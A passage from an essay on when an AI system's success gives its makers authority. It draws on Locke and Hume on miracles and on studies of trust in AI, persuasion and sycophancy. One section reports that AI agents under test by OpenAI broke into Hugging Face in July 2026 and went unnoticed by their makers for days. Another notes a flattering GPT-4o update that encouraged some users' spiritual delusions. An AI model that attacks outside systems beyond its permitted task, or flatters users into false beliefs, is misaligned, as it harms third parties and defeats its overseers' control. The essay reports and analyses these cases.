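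Two more equally reliable witnesses would raise the figure to 99.9% if all three made mistakes independently. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, used this kind of reasoning against Hume in 1838. Hume's best reply is that witnesses to religious miracles are rarely so reliable or so independent. He said that people enjoy wonder, and that a believer may knowingly tell a false story for a holy cause.

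The second premise requires people to know what nature can do. Baruch Spinoza argued in the chapter *Of Miracles* of his *Theological-Political Treatise* that people call an event a miracle when they can't explain it by comparing it with something familiar. Their surprise shows the limits of their knowledge, not of nature. Hume mentions an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. If a traveller had shown him a frozen lake instead of describing one, the prince might have thought it a miracle.

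Locke accepts much of this. He says the same event will unavoidably be a miracle to one spectator and not to another, and he doubts that even learned people can tell what is beyond the power of every created being.

Spinoza also objects to the third premise. A limited event shows at most that its cause was more powerful than the event, not that its cause was infinitely powerful. It may not even show that there was one powerful cause, because several weaker ones can combine, as when several people of ordinary strength carry a grand piano up to the fourth floor.

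Rival miracles are a problem for the fourth premise. Many religions that contradict one another report miracles, so if the reports are all true, some miracles support a false message. Hume concluded that the evidence for each religion's miracles counts against those of the others. He compared this with a trial in which two witnesses accuse a man of a crime and two more swear that he was 200 leagues away at the time. Spinoza pointed out that scripture allows for miracles that support a false message, because Deuteronomy tells people not to follow a prophet who leads them to other gods, even if his signs come true.

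Locke had answered the objection about rival miracles decades before Hume made it. In Exodus, Pharaoh's sorcerers produced snakes, blood and frogs, just as Moses did. Locke admits that if matters had ended there, nobody could have told which side spoke for God. But Moses's snake ate the others, and then he produced lice, which the sorcerers couldn't. Locke's rule is to believe the side that shows the greater power, since God is stronger than any rival and would not let an impostor outdo his messenger.

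Normally, the weaker evidence in a dispute still counts for something. Rockwood (2022), in *Locke and Hume on competing miracles*, explains why Locke thinks it counts for nothing when religions have competing miracles. If you know in advance that the true religion will have the greatest miracles, and one religion has them, you can dismiss the lesser miracles of the others as misleading, even if they really happened. Similarly, if a town always gave its real mayor the tallest hat, a stranger in a tall hat might confuse visitors, but only until someone arrived in a taller one.

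This answer depends entirely on the guarantee. Locke derives it from God's power and goodness, and Rockwood explains in *Locke on Reason, Revelation, and Miracles* that Locke thought people could prove God's existence without revelation. Someone who doubts that such a God exists has no reason to expect the greater wonder to accompany the truer message. The rule also makes belief provisional, since Locke says that Christianity stands until somebody performs greater miracles than Jesus and his apostles did.

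He argues that even the greatest miracle cannot vouch for a message that contradicts morality. Such a message cannot come from God, because God gave people reason to discover morality, and they need that same reason to distinguish revelation from imposture. So someone who sees a man part the sea must still rely partly on their own reason to decide whether to believe him.

### Enchanted determinism

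*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) describes how people talk about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The title refers to talk that presents these systems as magical and beyond present science, but also as able to detect patterns that reveal people's identities, emotions and character.

The sociologist Max Weber called modern life *disenchanted*, meaning that people no longer believed in mysterious forces and thought they could in principle master everything by calculation. Deep learning is calculation, yet Campolo and Crawford found leading researchers calling it magic. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that deep learning's success was "still a kind of magic" because nobody could fully explain it. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, compared AlphaZero's play to "chess from another dimension".

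Enchanted determinism takes hold when a system succeeds, at least by the measure its makers chose, whereas ordinary hype covers up a product's failures. Campolo and Crawford argue that enchanted determinism protects the makers in two ways. High accuracy draws attention away from whether anyone should be making such predictions at all. And if the system does harm, the makers can use its mysterious workings as an excuse, which Campolo and Crawford summarise as "how could we have known?"

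One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is a network that guessed sexual orientation from dating photographs. Given one picture of each person, it was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, while people recruited online were right 61% and 54% of the time. Its developers wrote that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret. Campolo and Crawford reply that beating one group of online workers shows very little about human ability in general, and even less about whether anyone should use a face to judge sexuality.

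Campolo and Crawford's evidence is a selection of quotations, which doesn't measure whether audiences excuse the makers of a system that seems magical. Some of the people quoted were complaining. Ali Rahimi of Google, for instance, called the field alchemy because researchers didn't understand why certain models worked. Plain explanations can mislead too. Campolo and Crawford write that AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, analysed "every possible move", but Go has far too many continuations for that, and AlphaGo's networks were useful because they picked out a few worth examining.

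Campolo and Crawford don't discuss Locke, and hardly anyone would argue for trusting an AI company in his form. As an analysis, though, his four steps help to show where the inference from a system to its makers goes wrong:

1. The system produced the result.
2. The result exceeds what other people can do.
3. Only people with exceptional insight could have built the system.
4. People with such insight would not mislead the public or be badly mistaken.

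So people should believe what the makers say.

The first two premises can be much better supported than Locke's, which relied on events nobody can repeat, such as the parting of the sea. Anyone with a computer and some time can recheck a Lean proof.

Spinoza's point about combined causes is an objection to the third premise. A language model also depends on chips from other companies, text written by millions of people, and published research. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. A model's success shows that all these causes together were enough, but not how much of the credit belongs to the people whose company announced it.

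The fourth premise is the weakest, because nothing in the case of AI corresponds to God's goodness. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could lead to human extinction, while LeCun has called such fears ridiculous. If the success of their work were evidence for what they say about the danger, it would support both of these opposing views.

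Locke would tell us to look for the greater power, but he relied on a guarantee that we don't have, since no one ensures that the company with the best model also has the truest opinions. If someone did, the right policy on AI would change whenever a company with different opinions released a better model.

Campolo and Crawford's two ingredients also conflict. Makers who deserve to be believed because they understood their system can't excuse its failures by calling it mysterious. If they didn't understand it, they had all the more reason to test it, as a company does before it sells a drug whose action it can't explain.

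### Training, understanding and control

What success does show is that the makers know how to train such a system. This is a real skill, and part of it is quantitative. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues measured how a model's *loss*, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, depends on its size. With enough data and training, they found that roughly

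loss ∝ N^(−0.076),

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the size multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, so it cuts the loss by about 5%. OpenAI later used a curve of this kind to predict the final loss of its model GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and the prediction was accurate.

Few industries can forecast a product's performance so well before making it. But a loss is an average over a lot of text, so no one can tell from it whether the model will invent a legal case or flatter a user who is making a terrible decision. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) noted that some of the model's abilities remained hard to predict.

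Knowing how to train a system is also different from understanding it. People brewed beer for thousands of years before Louis Pasteur showed what yeast was doing in it. A good brewer's beer was excellent evidence that she knew which temperature and barrel to use, but not that she knew anything about microbes.

Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers don't understand how their own AI systems work, and that this concern is justified. He repeated his colleague Chris Olah's point that developers grow these systems more than they build them. They set the conditions, as a gardener does, but the exact structure that results is hard to predict or explain.

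He accepted that they have some understanding. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, in one medium-sized model. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. Researchers have made progress since, so his essay isn't enough to judge what they understand today. It does show that a company can build some of the best models in the world while its head says nobody there knows how they work.

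Training a system well also does not show that its makers can control it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find until the 20th that its own agents had probably been responsible. METR, which investigated independently, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

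The more skill the agents needed to do this, the stronger the evidence that OpenAI trained them well but supervised them poorly. Someone who took the agents' ability as evidence of the company's general competence would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

One incident can't show how often OpenAI loses control of its systems. The company published a report and let outsiders investigate, which is some evidence of candour, though it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had been the first to reveal the attack.

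### Judgement outside the field

Reporters regularly ask the heads of AI companies about unemployment, education, war and the meaning of life. The answers are often examples of what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls "epistemic trespassing", in which experts pass judgement on questions in a field where they lack expertise. His 2019 paper of that name gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, against the view of most medical researchers.

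An expert who enters another field may lack its evidence, its skills or both. Lacking the skills is a particular problem because people often need them to notice their own mistakes. A chemist who misreads a clinical trial may feel as sure as when he reads a chemistry paper correctly, and his success in chemistry may make him overconfident.

Many questions about AI are what Ballantyne calls *hybridised*, meaning that answering them takes evidence and skills from several fields. Suppose a government is considering whether to require a licence for very large models. It needs to know what the models can do, which their makers may know best. It also needs to know whether inspectors could enforce the rules, what licences would do to competition, and how much risk the public should have to accept. A legislator who has never trained a model trespasses too if she dismisses what the makers say about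 the models' abilities.

Experts can also do good work outside their field. In 1980, Luis Alvarez, a Nobel laureate in physics, proposed with his son Walter, a geologist, and two chemists that an asteroid impact had killed off the dinosaurs. They offered as evidence a layer of iridium-rich clay that other scientists could examine, so researchers in the relevant fields could judge the idea without relying on Alvarez's success in physics.

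A company head who predicts that AI will replace most office workers can give the data and reasoning behind the claim, so that an economist can check whether it confuses tasks with whole jobs. Checking the prediction doesn't settle what people owe to those who lose their jobs, and skill at training neural networks gives no one special authority on that question.

### The case for the makers

Outsiders don't necessarily know better than developers. Some of today's leading developers risked their careers and a great deal of money on scaling, the idea that bigger models with more data and computing power would keep improving, when many experts doubted it. Much of what those developers expected has happened.

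How much credit a system's makers deserve for its success depends on how many groups were trying different approaches. Suppose 20 groups of equally ignorant researchers each back a different approach, and exactly one approach works. The group that chose it will look farsighted even though it knew no more than the others, and reporters will write about its vision and ignore the other 19 groups.

The scaling bet was better than a lucky guess, because Kaplan and colleagues published their curves before OpenAI released GPT-3, the model that first persuaded many people, and later models kept improving. That is good evidence that the bet's supporters understood something about scaling that their critics had missed, but it doesn't show that they were better than their critics at predicting what AI would do to elections.

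Makers also see systems before anyone else. For a few days in September 2026, people at OpenAI knew that they had a probable solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, while a forecaster elsewhere had only older models and rumours to go on. This early access gives makers a considerable advantage in predicting what AI will be able to do in the next few months, but a smaller one in predicting the next decade, since nobody has yet seen the systems that will exist then.

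Evidence suggests that other people's forecasts have been too cautious. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked for the probability that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists gave an average of 8.6%, and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records on other questions, gave 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced results at that standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark performance suggests that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

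This is a good reason to take the makers' faster forecasts seriously, but it doesn't show that they are right. If a passenger says a drive will take five hours, the driver says one, and it takes three, both were wrong. The institute's finding is also about progress on benchmarks. Experts could underestimate how fast test scores will rise and still be right that businesses will take years to change how they work.

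### Forecasts against outcomes

A better test of the makers' foresight is to compare what they said, with dates, to what happened. The table gives some well-known examples.

| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | Deep Blue beat Kasparov after 40 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within 5 years, or perhaps 10 | Programs do well on some tasks, but hospitals still need radiologists |
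| Mark Zuckerberg, January 2025 | Meta and others will probably have an AI in 2025 that can work as a mid-level engineer | No agreed test |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in 3 to 6 months, and perhaps essentially all of it in 12 | Over 80% at Anthropic after 14 months |

Simon and Newell are the closest precedent for today's makers. They had helped to build the Logic Theorist, a program that proved dozens of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, so their credentials were as good as anyone's. They correctly predicted that a computer would become the best chess player, but it happened 30 years later than they said.

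Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly, that he had been thinking of image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. But he had advised people to stop training radiologists, and that advice depended on the timing. A hospital that followed it would have been short of radiologists well before any program could replace them.

Zuckerberg's forecast is harder to score. Coding systems improved greatly during 2025, but "mid-level engineer" could mean someone who can write a working function or someone who can be left in charge of a project for a month. The forecast allows both readings, so it could be defended after almost any outcome and deserves little credit if it seems to come true.

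Amodei's prediction was much more specific. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said AI would be writing 90% of code between June and September 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its products and tools in May 2026. The share was therefore apparently still below 90% eight months after the later date, even at a company with strong reasons to use Claude. It was presumably lower across all companies.

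In October 2025, Amodei said that the 90% forecast had already come true within Anthropic and at some of its customers. This is hard to reconcile with the later figure unless the two were measured differently. "Written by AI" might include code that a person wrote with AI's help, or cover only some teams. It would be easier to tell who was right if he had named the measure in advance.

He was nevertheless right on an important point, that Claude's share would rise sharply. According to the same Anthropic report, it was in the low single digits before February 2025. A prediction in March that it would reach 20% by May 2026 would have sounded more sensible than Amodei's but been much further from the truth.

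Four famous forecasts aren't a fair sample, because bold predictions get more attention and are more likely to be remembered. A proper record would include every dated forecast that a maker gave, with probabilities, so that others could calculate a Brier score. Still, OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss accurately, while the makers in the table did worse on dates. The loss depended on things that OpenAI could measure and control, whereas how soon hospitals stop needing radiologists also depends on what hospitals do.

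### Interest and secrecy

Hume advised giving "a very academic faith to every report which favours the passion of the reporter", where "academic" means sceptical. AI companies have an obvious interest in reports that their models are extraordinary, because such reports attract customers, investors and staff. The reports may still be true, but we have to ask how likely the company would have been to publish the same report if its model were ordinary.

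Whether a system's success vouches for its makers depends largely on what the report of that success could leave out. In an invented example, a strong model passes a certain kind of test 70% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, and the outcomes of different tests are independent.

| What the public learns | Likelihood ratio, strong to weak |
|---|---|
| The model passed a single test announced in advance | 3.5 |
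| The model passed at least one of ten tests | about 1.1 |
| The model passed exactly seven of ten tests | about 340 |

The first ratio is 0.7 / 0.2. In the second row, the company runs ten tests and announces that the model passed one, without mentioning the others. A weak model passes at least one of ten with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, and a strong one almost certainly does, so the announcement is very weak evidence that the model is strong. In the third row, the company admits to three failures, and its report is about 300 times as strong as evidence as the second row's announcement.

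All of this can happen without the company lying or even intending to mislead, because a press office will naturally choose the best result.

Withholding information can also be evidence. Restaurants in England receive hygiene ratings but don't have to display them. A diner who sees no sticker in the window can reasonably suspect that the rating is poor, because a restaurant with top marks would want people to know. Similarly, if a company could easily publish all its test results but releases only some, the rest are probably less flattering.

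However, AI companies have better reasons for secrecy than restaurants do. They may want to protect a method from competitors or avoid publishing something that would help an attacker. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has such a reason or is hiding something embarrassing, and even a secret kept for a good reason leaves them with less evidence. For example, when OpenAI at first withheld its Yang–Mills proof, most physicists could not judge it, whatever the company's motive.

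A statement that goes against a company's interest deserves more weight than one that serves it. Amodei's admission that developers don't understand their models is more convincing than if he had claimed they do. Warnings of danger are harder to judge because they can also serve the company's interest. A company that calls its own model too dangerous to release may lose sales, but it also advertises how powerful the model is, and any strict rules that follow may be easier for a large company to meet than for a small rival.

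Hume discusses the historian Tacitus's report that the emperor Vespasian healed a blind man and a lame man in Alexandria. According to Tacitus, eyewitnesses still said so after Vespasian's family had lost power and could no longer reward them for lying. Hume thought there could hardly be better testimony for a falsehood. Former employees of AI companies are in a somewhat similar position once they no longer hold shares. They have less reason to praise their old employer, though some may have a grievance, and like Vespasian's witnesses they can be sincere and mistaken.

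### What an outside audit adds

An outside auditor can choose the tests, see the failures and publish the result whether or not the company likes it. Even well-meaning insiders miss errors, as OpenAI's mathematicians did when they accepted a wrong answer to one of the *First Proof* questions.

Volkswagen's diesel cars show why the choice of tests matters. They passed the official emissions tests in the laboratory, but in 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that two models emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides when driven on ordinary roads. Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the official test and reduced emissions while it lasted, so more laboratory tests of the same kind would only have added to the false evidence that the cars were clean. The deception itself showed that Volkswagen's engineers were highly skilled.

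Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that a system has a serious hidden fault. An auditor finds such a fault 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. After a clean report, the chance of a fault is

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09.

But if the company secretly hires three such auditors to work independently and publishes only a clean report, the chance falls only to about 17%. The public sees the same report either way, so it also needs to know how many audits the company commissioned.

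It also matters who pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, earned more from Enron for consulting than for the audit. An AI auditor that depends on a developer for income, or for permission to test the next model, has a weaker version of the same problem. Auditors can also be limited by their access to evidence. METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, relied partly on scores from OpenAI itself.

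An audit should state what the auditors could see, who chose the tests, who paid for the audit, and whether the company could have stopped publication. It is evidence only about what the auditors examined, so a clean audit of a model's behaviour doesn't show that the company's security is good. To find out whether a company would notice its own AI agents attacking someone else, auditors would have to test the company's monitoring, for example by staging a harmless incident without warning and timing how long the staff take to trace it.

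## Why people see authority in AI systems

In the television comedy *Little Britain*, a hospital clerk tells a mother that her child, who has come for a routine procedure, is due for a joint replacement. When the mother protests, the clerk replies, "the computer says no". Milella and Cabitza (2026) retell the scene in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* as an example of someone using a computer's output to justify a decision.

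*Perceived authority* is the authority people grant a source, whereas *warranted authority* is the authority its reliability and honesty justify. The two often differ. People can leave a safe building because a stranger in a hard hat tells them to, or stay at their desks during a real fire alarm.

Knowing why people trust a system doesn't settle whether they should. A patient who trusts a good doctor only because she wears a white coat still gets good advice, but he is lucky, because he would have trusted a bad doctor in the same coat just as much. When a feature makes an AI system seem authoritative, a useful question is whether the system would still have that feature if it were wrong.

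### Visible reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps often make the answer more accurate. Users may see the full steps, a summary by a smaller model, or only a label such as "analysing". The version they see may not match how the model reached its answer.

Lack and colleagues argue that these displays make a system appear to think. They don't claim that this alone makes people defer to it, since everyone thinks, but many people wouldn't be trusted to calculate a dose. The user must also believe that the system is better than she is. Lack and colleagues suggest that she comes to believe this by combining the old idea that machines are precise and objective with the newer idea that language models understand what they are talking about.

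One good result can lead to general trust. A user who sees careful-looking steps behind a correct answer may conclude that the system reasons carefully, and so expect good answers on other subjects.

Lack and colleagues did not test this argument in an experiment either, but they cite experiments that support parts of it. Yifan Ding and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Lack and colleagues treat this as evidence about explanations, but a citation only tells readers where to look for support, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about displayed reasoning.

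A 1970s experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues suggests that an empty reason can persuade people when the request is small. They asked people at a photocopier to let someone go first. When that person had only five pages, 60% agreed without a reason, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information. With 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than none. People may likewise examine a chatbot's reasons more closely when accepting a bad answer would do them more harm.

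However, high stakes don't always protect people. Maia Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients in written cases. When a program recommended the wrong drug and gave a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose worse than they did without the program. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that a deliberately biased program lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations showing what the program had looked at barely helped, and accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

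Expertise seems to affect how readily people follow AI. Lack and colleagues cite experiments on skin diseases by Xuhai Xu and colleagues (2026), in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the program too readily, while experienced doctors resisted its mistakes better.

These experiments show that adding an explanation to a wrong answer can make people more likely to accept it. None of them tested the argument's further claim that seeing a system reason well about one subject makes people trust it on another.

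### A disposition to trust machines

Some people may be more inclined than others to see authority in a machine. Milella and Cabitza use the term *algority* for the tendency to grant algorithms authority where one might otherwise defer to human experts. They surveyed 610 people in Italy, starting with computer science students in Milan and recruiting others through them.

The survey used five items to measure trust in automation ("I can rely on the system"), nine to measure belief in its near-perfection ("Automated systems have 100% perfect performance"), and six to measure respect for authority and tradition. It then described situations. In one, a satnav and a friend give different directions to the friend's house. In another, the respondent faces trial for a crime they didn't commit and can choose to be tried by judges, a jury, an AI system or a combination of these.

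People who trusted automation more were somewhat more willing to see algorithms replace human judgement (a correlation of 0.26, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They were also more likely to expect AI to make fewer errors than renowned experts (0.22), to prefer AI in the criminal trial (0.18) and to follow the satnav (0.16). Belief in near-perfect automation had similar but mostly weaker correlations.

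These effects are small. Squaring the largest correlation gives about 0.07, so differences in trust account for roughly 7% of the variation in people's ranks on that question. Respect for authority had a slight negative correlation with wanting AI at the trial (−0.11), which is weak evidence that algority isn't just a general liking for authority.

A survey of this kind can't show what causes what. Trust in automation may lead people to expect fewer errors, or years of using a reliable satnav may have produced both. Some of the correlation is also to be expected, because "Automated systems generally work well" and "AI makes fewer errors than experts" are nearly the same opinion. Respondents only reported what they would do, which may differ from what they actually did. They were mostly young, and they answered between November 2022 and January 2024, when many people had barely used a language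 model.

A survey also cannot show whether anyone's trust is excessive. A driver who follows a satnav instead of a friend's directions counts as more deferential to machines, but may also arrive sooner.

### Predictions that seem to fit

In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, gave each one a description of their character. On average, they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5. He had given them all the same text, which he had put together from an astrology book. It said, for instance, that the reader was sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved.

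The *Barnum effect* is people's tendency to accept vague statements that fit almost anyone as accurate descriptions of themselves. It is stronger when the statements are flattering and when people believe in the authority of whoever makes them. The psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test, then gave them all the same description regardless of their answers. The students were often right that the description fitted them, but they mistakenly took this as a sign that Forer had learned something about them.

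Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, ran a similar experiment with AI. They had 238 people answer questions about their birth and personality and play an investment game. Each person then received three predictions about how they would invest, supposedly from astrology, a personality test and an AI model. The researchers had written the predictions in advance, and all three were nearly the same apart from their opening lines. Half the participants were told that they were rational investors who would do well, and the other half that they were impulsive and would do badly.

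People found the predictions quite convincing. Women with a bachelor's degree who received good news, the reference group for the analysis, rated the AI prediction about 5.1 out of 7 for validity. They rated the astrological version 0.66 points lower and the personality version about the same as the AI one. Bad news lowered the rating by 1.19 points, whatever the source, so whether the prediction was flattering mattered more than whether it came from AI or astrology.

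People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI one, and people with stronger paranormal beliefs gave AI higher ratings. Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition". The first finding is not very surprising, because someone who thinks of herself as a rational investor has a reason to agree with all three texts. That doesn't explain the second finding, but the scale of paranormal beliefs includes belief in God and an afterlife, so a high scorer isn't necessarily superstitious in the ordinary sense. Lee and colleagues found no clear sign that analytical thinkers were more sceptical.

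The participants had also been misled about where the predictions came from. People don't have to be especially gullible to believe a researcher who says a prediction is personal.

A modern chatbot can go beyond Barnum statements because it can use what a person has told it, but this doesn't necessarily make it seem wiser. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, participants felt more influenced by an AI system that took their personal context into account. However, the researchers detected no effect on how intelligent or trustworthy participants thought the system was.

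People also act on the belief that AI can predict them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with real money in a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI system has predicted that you will take only B, and nothing if it has predicted that you will take both. The contents are fixed before you choose, so taking both always gives you $1 more than taking B alone. But if you think the system can predict you, taking only B may seem like a sign that B contains the $3.

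In the first experiment, 41% of participants took only box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel had supposedly filled it. In the second, the figures were 42–45% and 15%. The AI system made no real predictions, and nobody had told participants how accurate it was, but they estimated its accuracy at about 62%.

Even someone who treats her own choice as a sign of what is in the box should take both at that accuracy. If the system is right with probability *p*, taking only B earns 3*p* dollars on average and taking both earns 1 + 3(1 − *p*). The first is larger only if *p* is above two thirds. At 62%, the amounts are $1.86 and $2.14. (The 62% is an average, so some people may have rated the system highly enough to justify their choice, and others may simply have liked the gamble.)

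Naito and Shirado say that over 40% of participants treated AI as a predictive authority. This figure overstates the effect of AI, because many people took one box even when chance had filled it. The AI label accounts for only the difference between the two conditions, which is 15 to 30 points. Predictions by human experts also have this effect. In hypothetical situations such as a job interview, 37% made the equivalent choice when a human expert had predicted their behaviour, compared with 27% when AI had.

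People's belief in the AI's predictions persisted after some failures. In another experiment, the supposed AI always predicted that participants would take both boxes, and they saw the result after every round. By the fifth round, 31% still took only box B.

### Chatbots as spiritual guides

Rolling Stone reported in May 2025 that some users had gone much further and come to see ChatGPT as a source of spiritual revelation. One woman said that the chatbot had given her partner names such as "spiral starchild" and that he would listen to it over her. The next month, The New York Times reported on a woman who had asked ChatGPT whether it could put her in touch with a higher plane. It answered that the "guardians" were there, and she came to believe that one of them was her true partner.

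These accounts come from users and their families. They show that such cases exist, but not how common they are or whether the chatbot started the beliefs or only encouraged them. Unlike a Ouija board, which can also seem to deliver messages, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions at any hour in fluent, sympathetic prose.

A model that tends to agree with its users will also tend to agree with those who believe they have a special destiny. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Developers who talk about deep learning as magic also make a mystical interpretation easier to accept.

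### Why being convinced is weak evidence

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with some of the best human persuaders they could find. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

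In one experiment, debaters moved people by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. In another, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had trained against it.

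The total number of claims was a better predictor of each group's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. People were also poor at noticing errors, because the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

Someone who has just lost an argument to a persuasive AI system may feel that the system must be right. That feeling is weaker evidence the more often the system would also produce it when arguing for something false. In this invented example, each persuader argues for a claim that has an even chance of being true.

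| Persuader | Convinces you of a true claim | Convinces you of a false claim | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true once you are convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 20% | 5% | 4 | 80% |
| Brilliant | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | about 56% |

A brilliantly persuasive AI system convinces people far more often than a less skilled one, but being convinced by it is weaker evidence that it is right. A barrister who could get anyone acquitted would be an excellent person to hire, but her acquittals would be almost no evidence that her clients were innocent.

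Persuasive arguments are still worth considering. If a reader sees an AI-generated claim that a policy cut Sweden's emissions by a third, she can look up the figure and rely on that rather than on how convinced she felt. A few claims are more useful to her than many if she only has time to check a few.

The researchers had instructed the models to persuade, which differs from answering a factual question such as the boiling point of ethanol. In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had also dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation may therefore matter little in the long run, but many people talk to chatbots every day.

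### What happens when users push back

People often test whether someone really knows a subject by objecting and watching what happens. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied how 14 language models respond to this. They sorted objections into six types:

- the claim is false
- it lacks evidence
- the model isn't competent
- the answer contradicts established knowledge
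- the model has no right to give advice
- the advice could do harm

They then labelled 32,340 replies by whether the model kept its claim, whose authority it appealed to, how it treated the user and what support it gave.

Most replies (85%) included an apology, praise or some agreement, but 65% of all replies kept the model's original claim. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those still kept the claim. So a user who hears "I'm sorry, you're right to question that" may think the model has conceded when its answer hasn't changed.

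When users challenged advice, the models often referred them to someone else, such as a doctor or lawyer. This happened in 57% of replies about health advice but only 6% of replies on factual questions.

Models dropped a claim in anywhere from 0.8% of replies, for GPT-5.2, to 40%, for a small DeepSeek model. Objections such as "That's completely false" contain no evidence, so a model that responds by giving up a correct answer is reacting to the user's displeasure. If it later agrees with her, that gives her little independent confirmation. But firmness isn't a sign of knowledge either, because a model can stick to a wrong answer just as politely. Alnasser and colleagues describe the replies without judging which were appropriate, and another language model did most of the labelling. Its labels for what happened to the claim matched a human expert's 71% of the time, about as often as two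 human experts matched each other.

A user can learn more about a model by disputing an answer she knows is right. If the model abandons the answer, its agreement is weak evidence that a claim is true.

### When people trust algorithms too little

People also reject algorithms that outperform humans. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) had people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to human ones. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*.

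Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*. When people estimated someone's weight from a photograph or predicted how popular a song would be, they followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. The preference was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. Professional forecasters followed the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

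These findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants generally had not seen the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst and colleagues' had. People may expect a machine to be nearly perfect, then lose too much trust in it when it turns out to be good but imperfect. They may stop using it after a few mistakes, even if they would forgive a person for many more.

How much people rely on algorithms also depends on the task. Michael Yeomans and colleagues (2019) found that a program was better than strangers, friends or family at predicting which jokes someone would find funny, but people still preferred to rely on other people. Milella and Cabitza mention other work in which people relied more on algorithms for numerical questions with a correct answer.

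Experts can make the same mistake at work. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists a program's predictions, which did not uniformly improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading of the scan. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image, so they could take the program's agreement as stronger confirmation than it was.

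### Bringing trust closer to reliability

Lack and colleagues describe an AI-enabled washing machine that always underestimates how long a cycle will take. Its owner soon learns to allow for this, because she can see when the cycle ends. But someone who gets a wrong answer about a tax rule from a chatbot may never find out. Most people don't check sources, either. Lack and colleagues cite research on Google's AI summaries in which fewer than 1% of searchers clicked through to a source.

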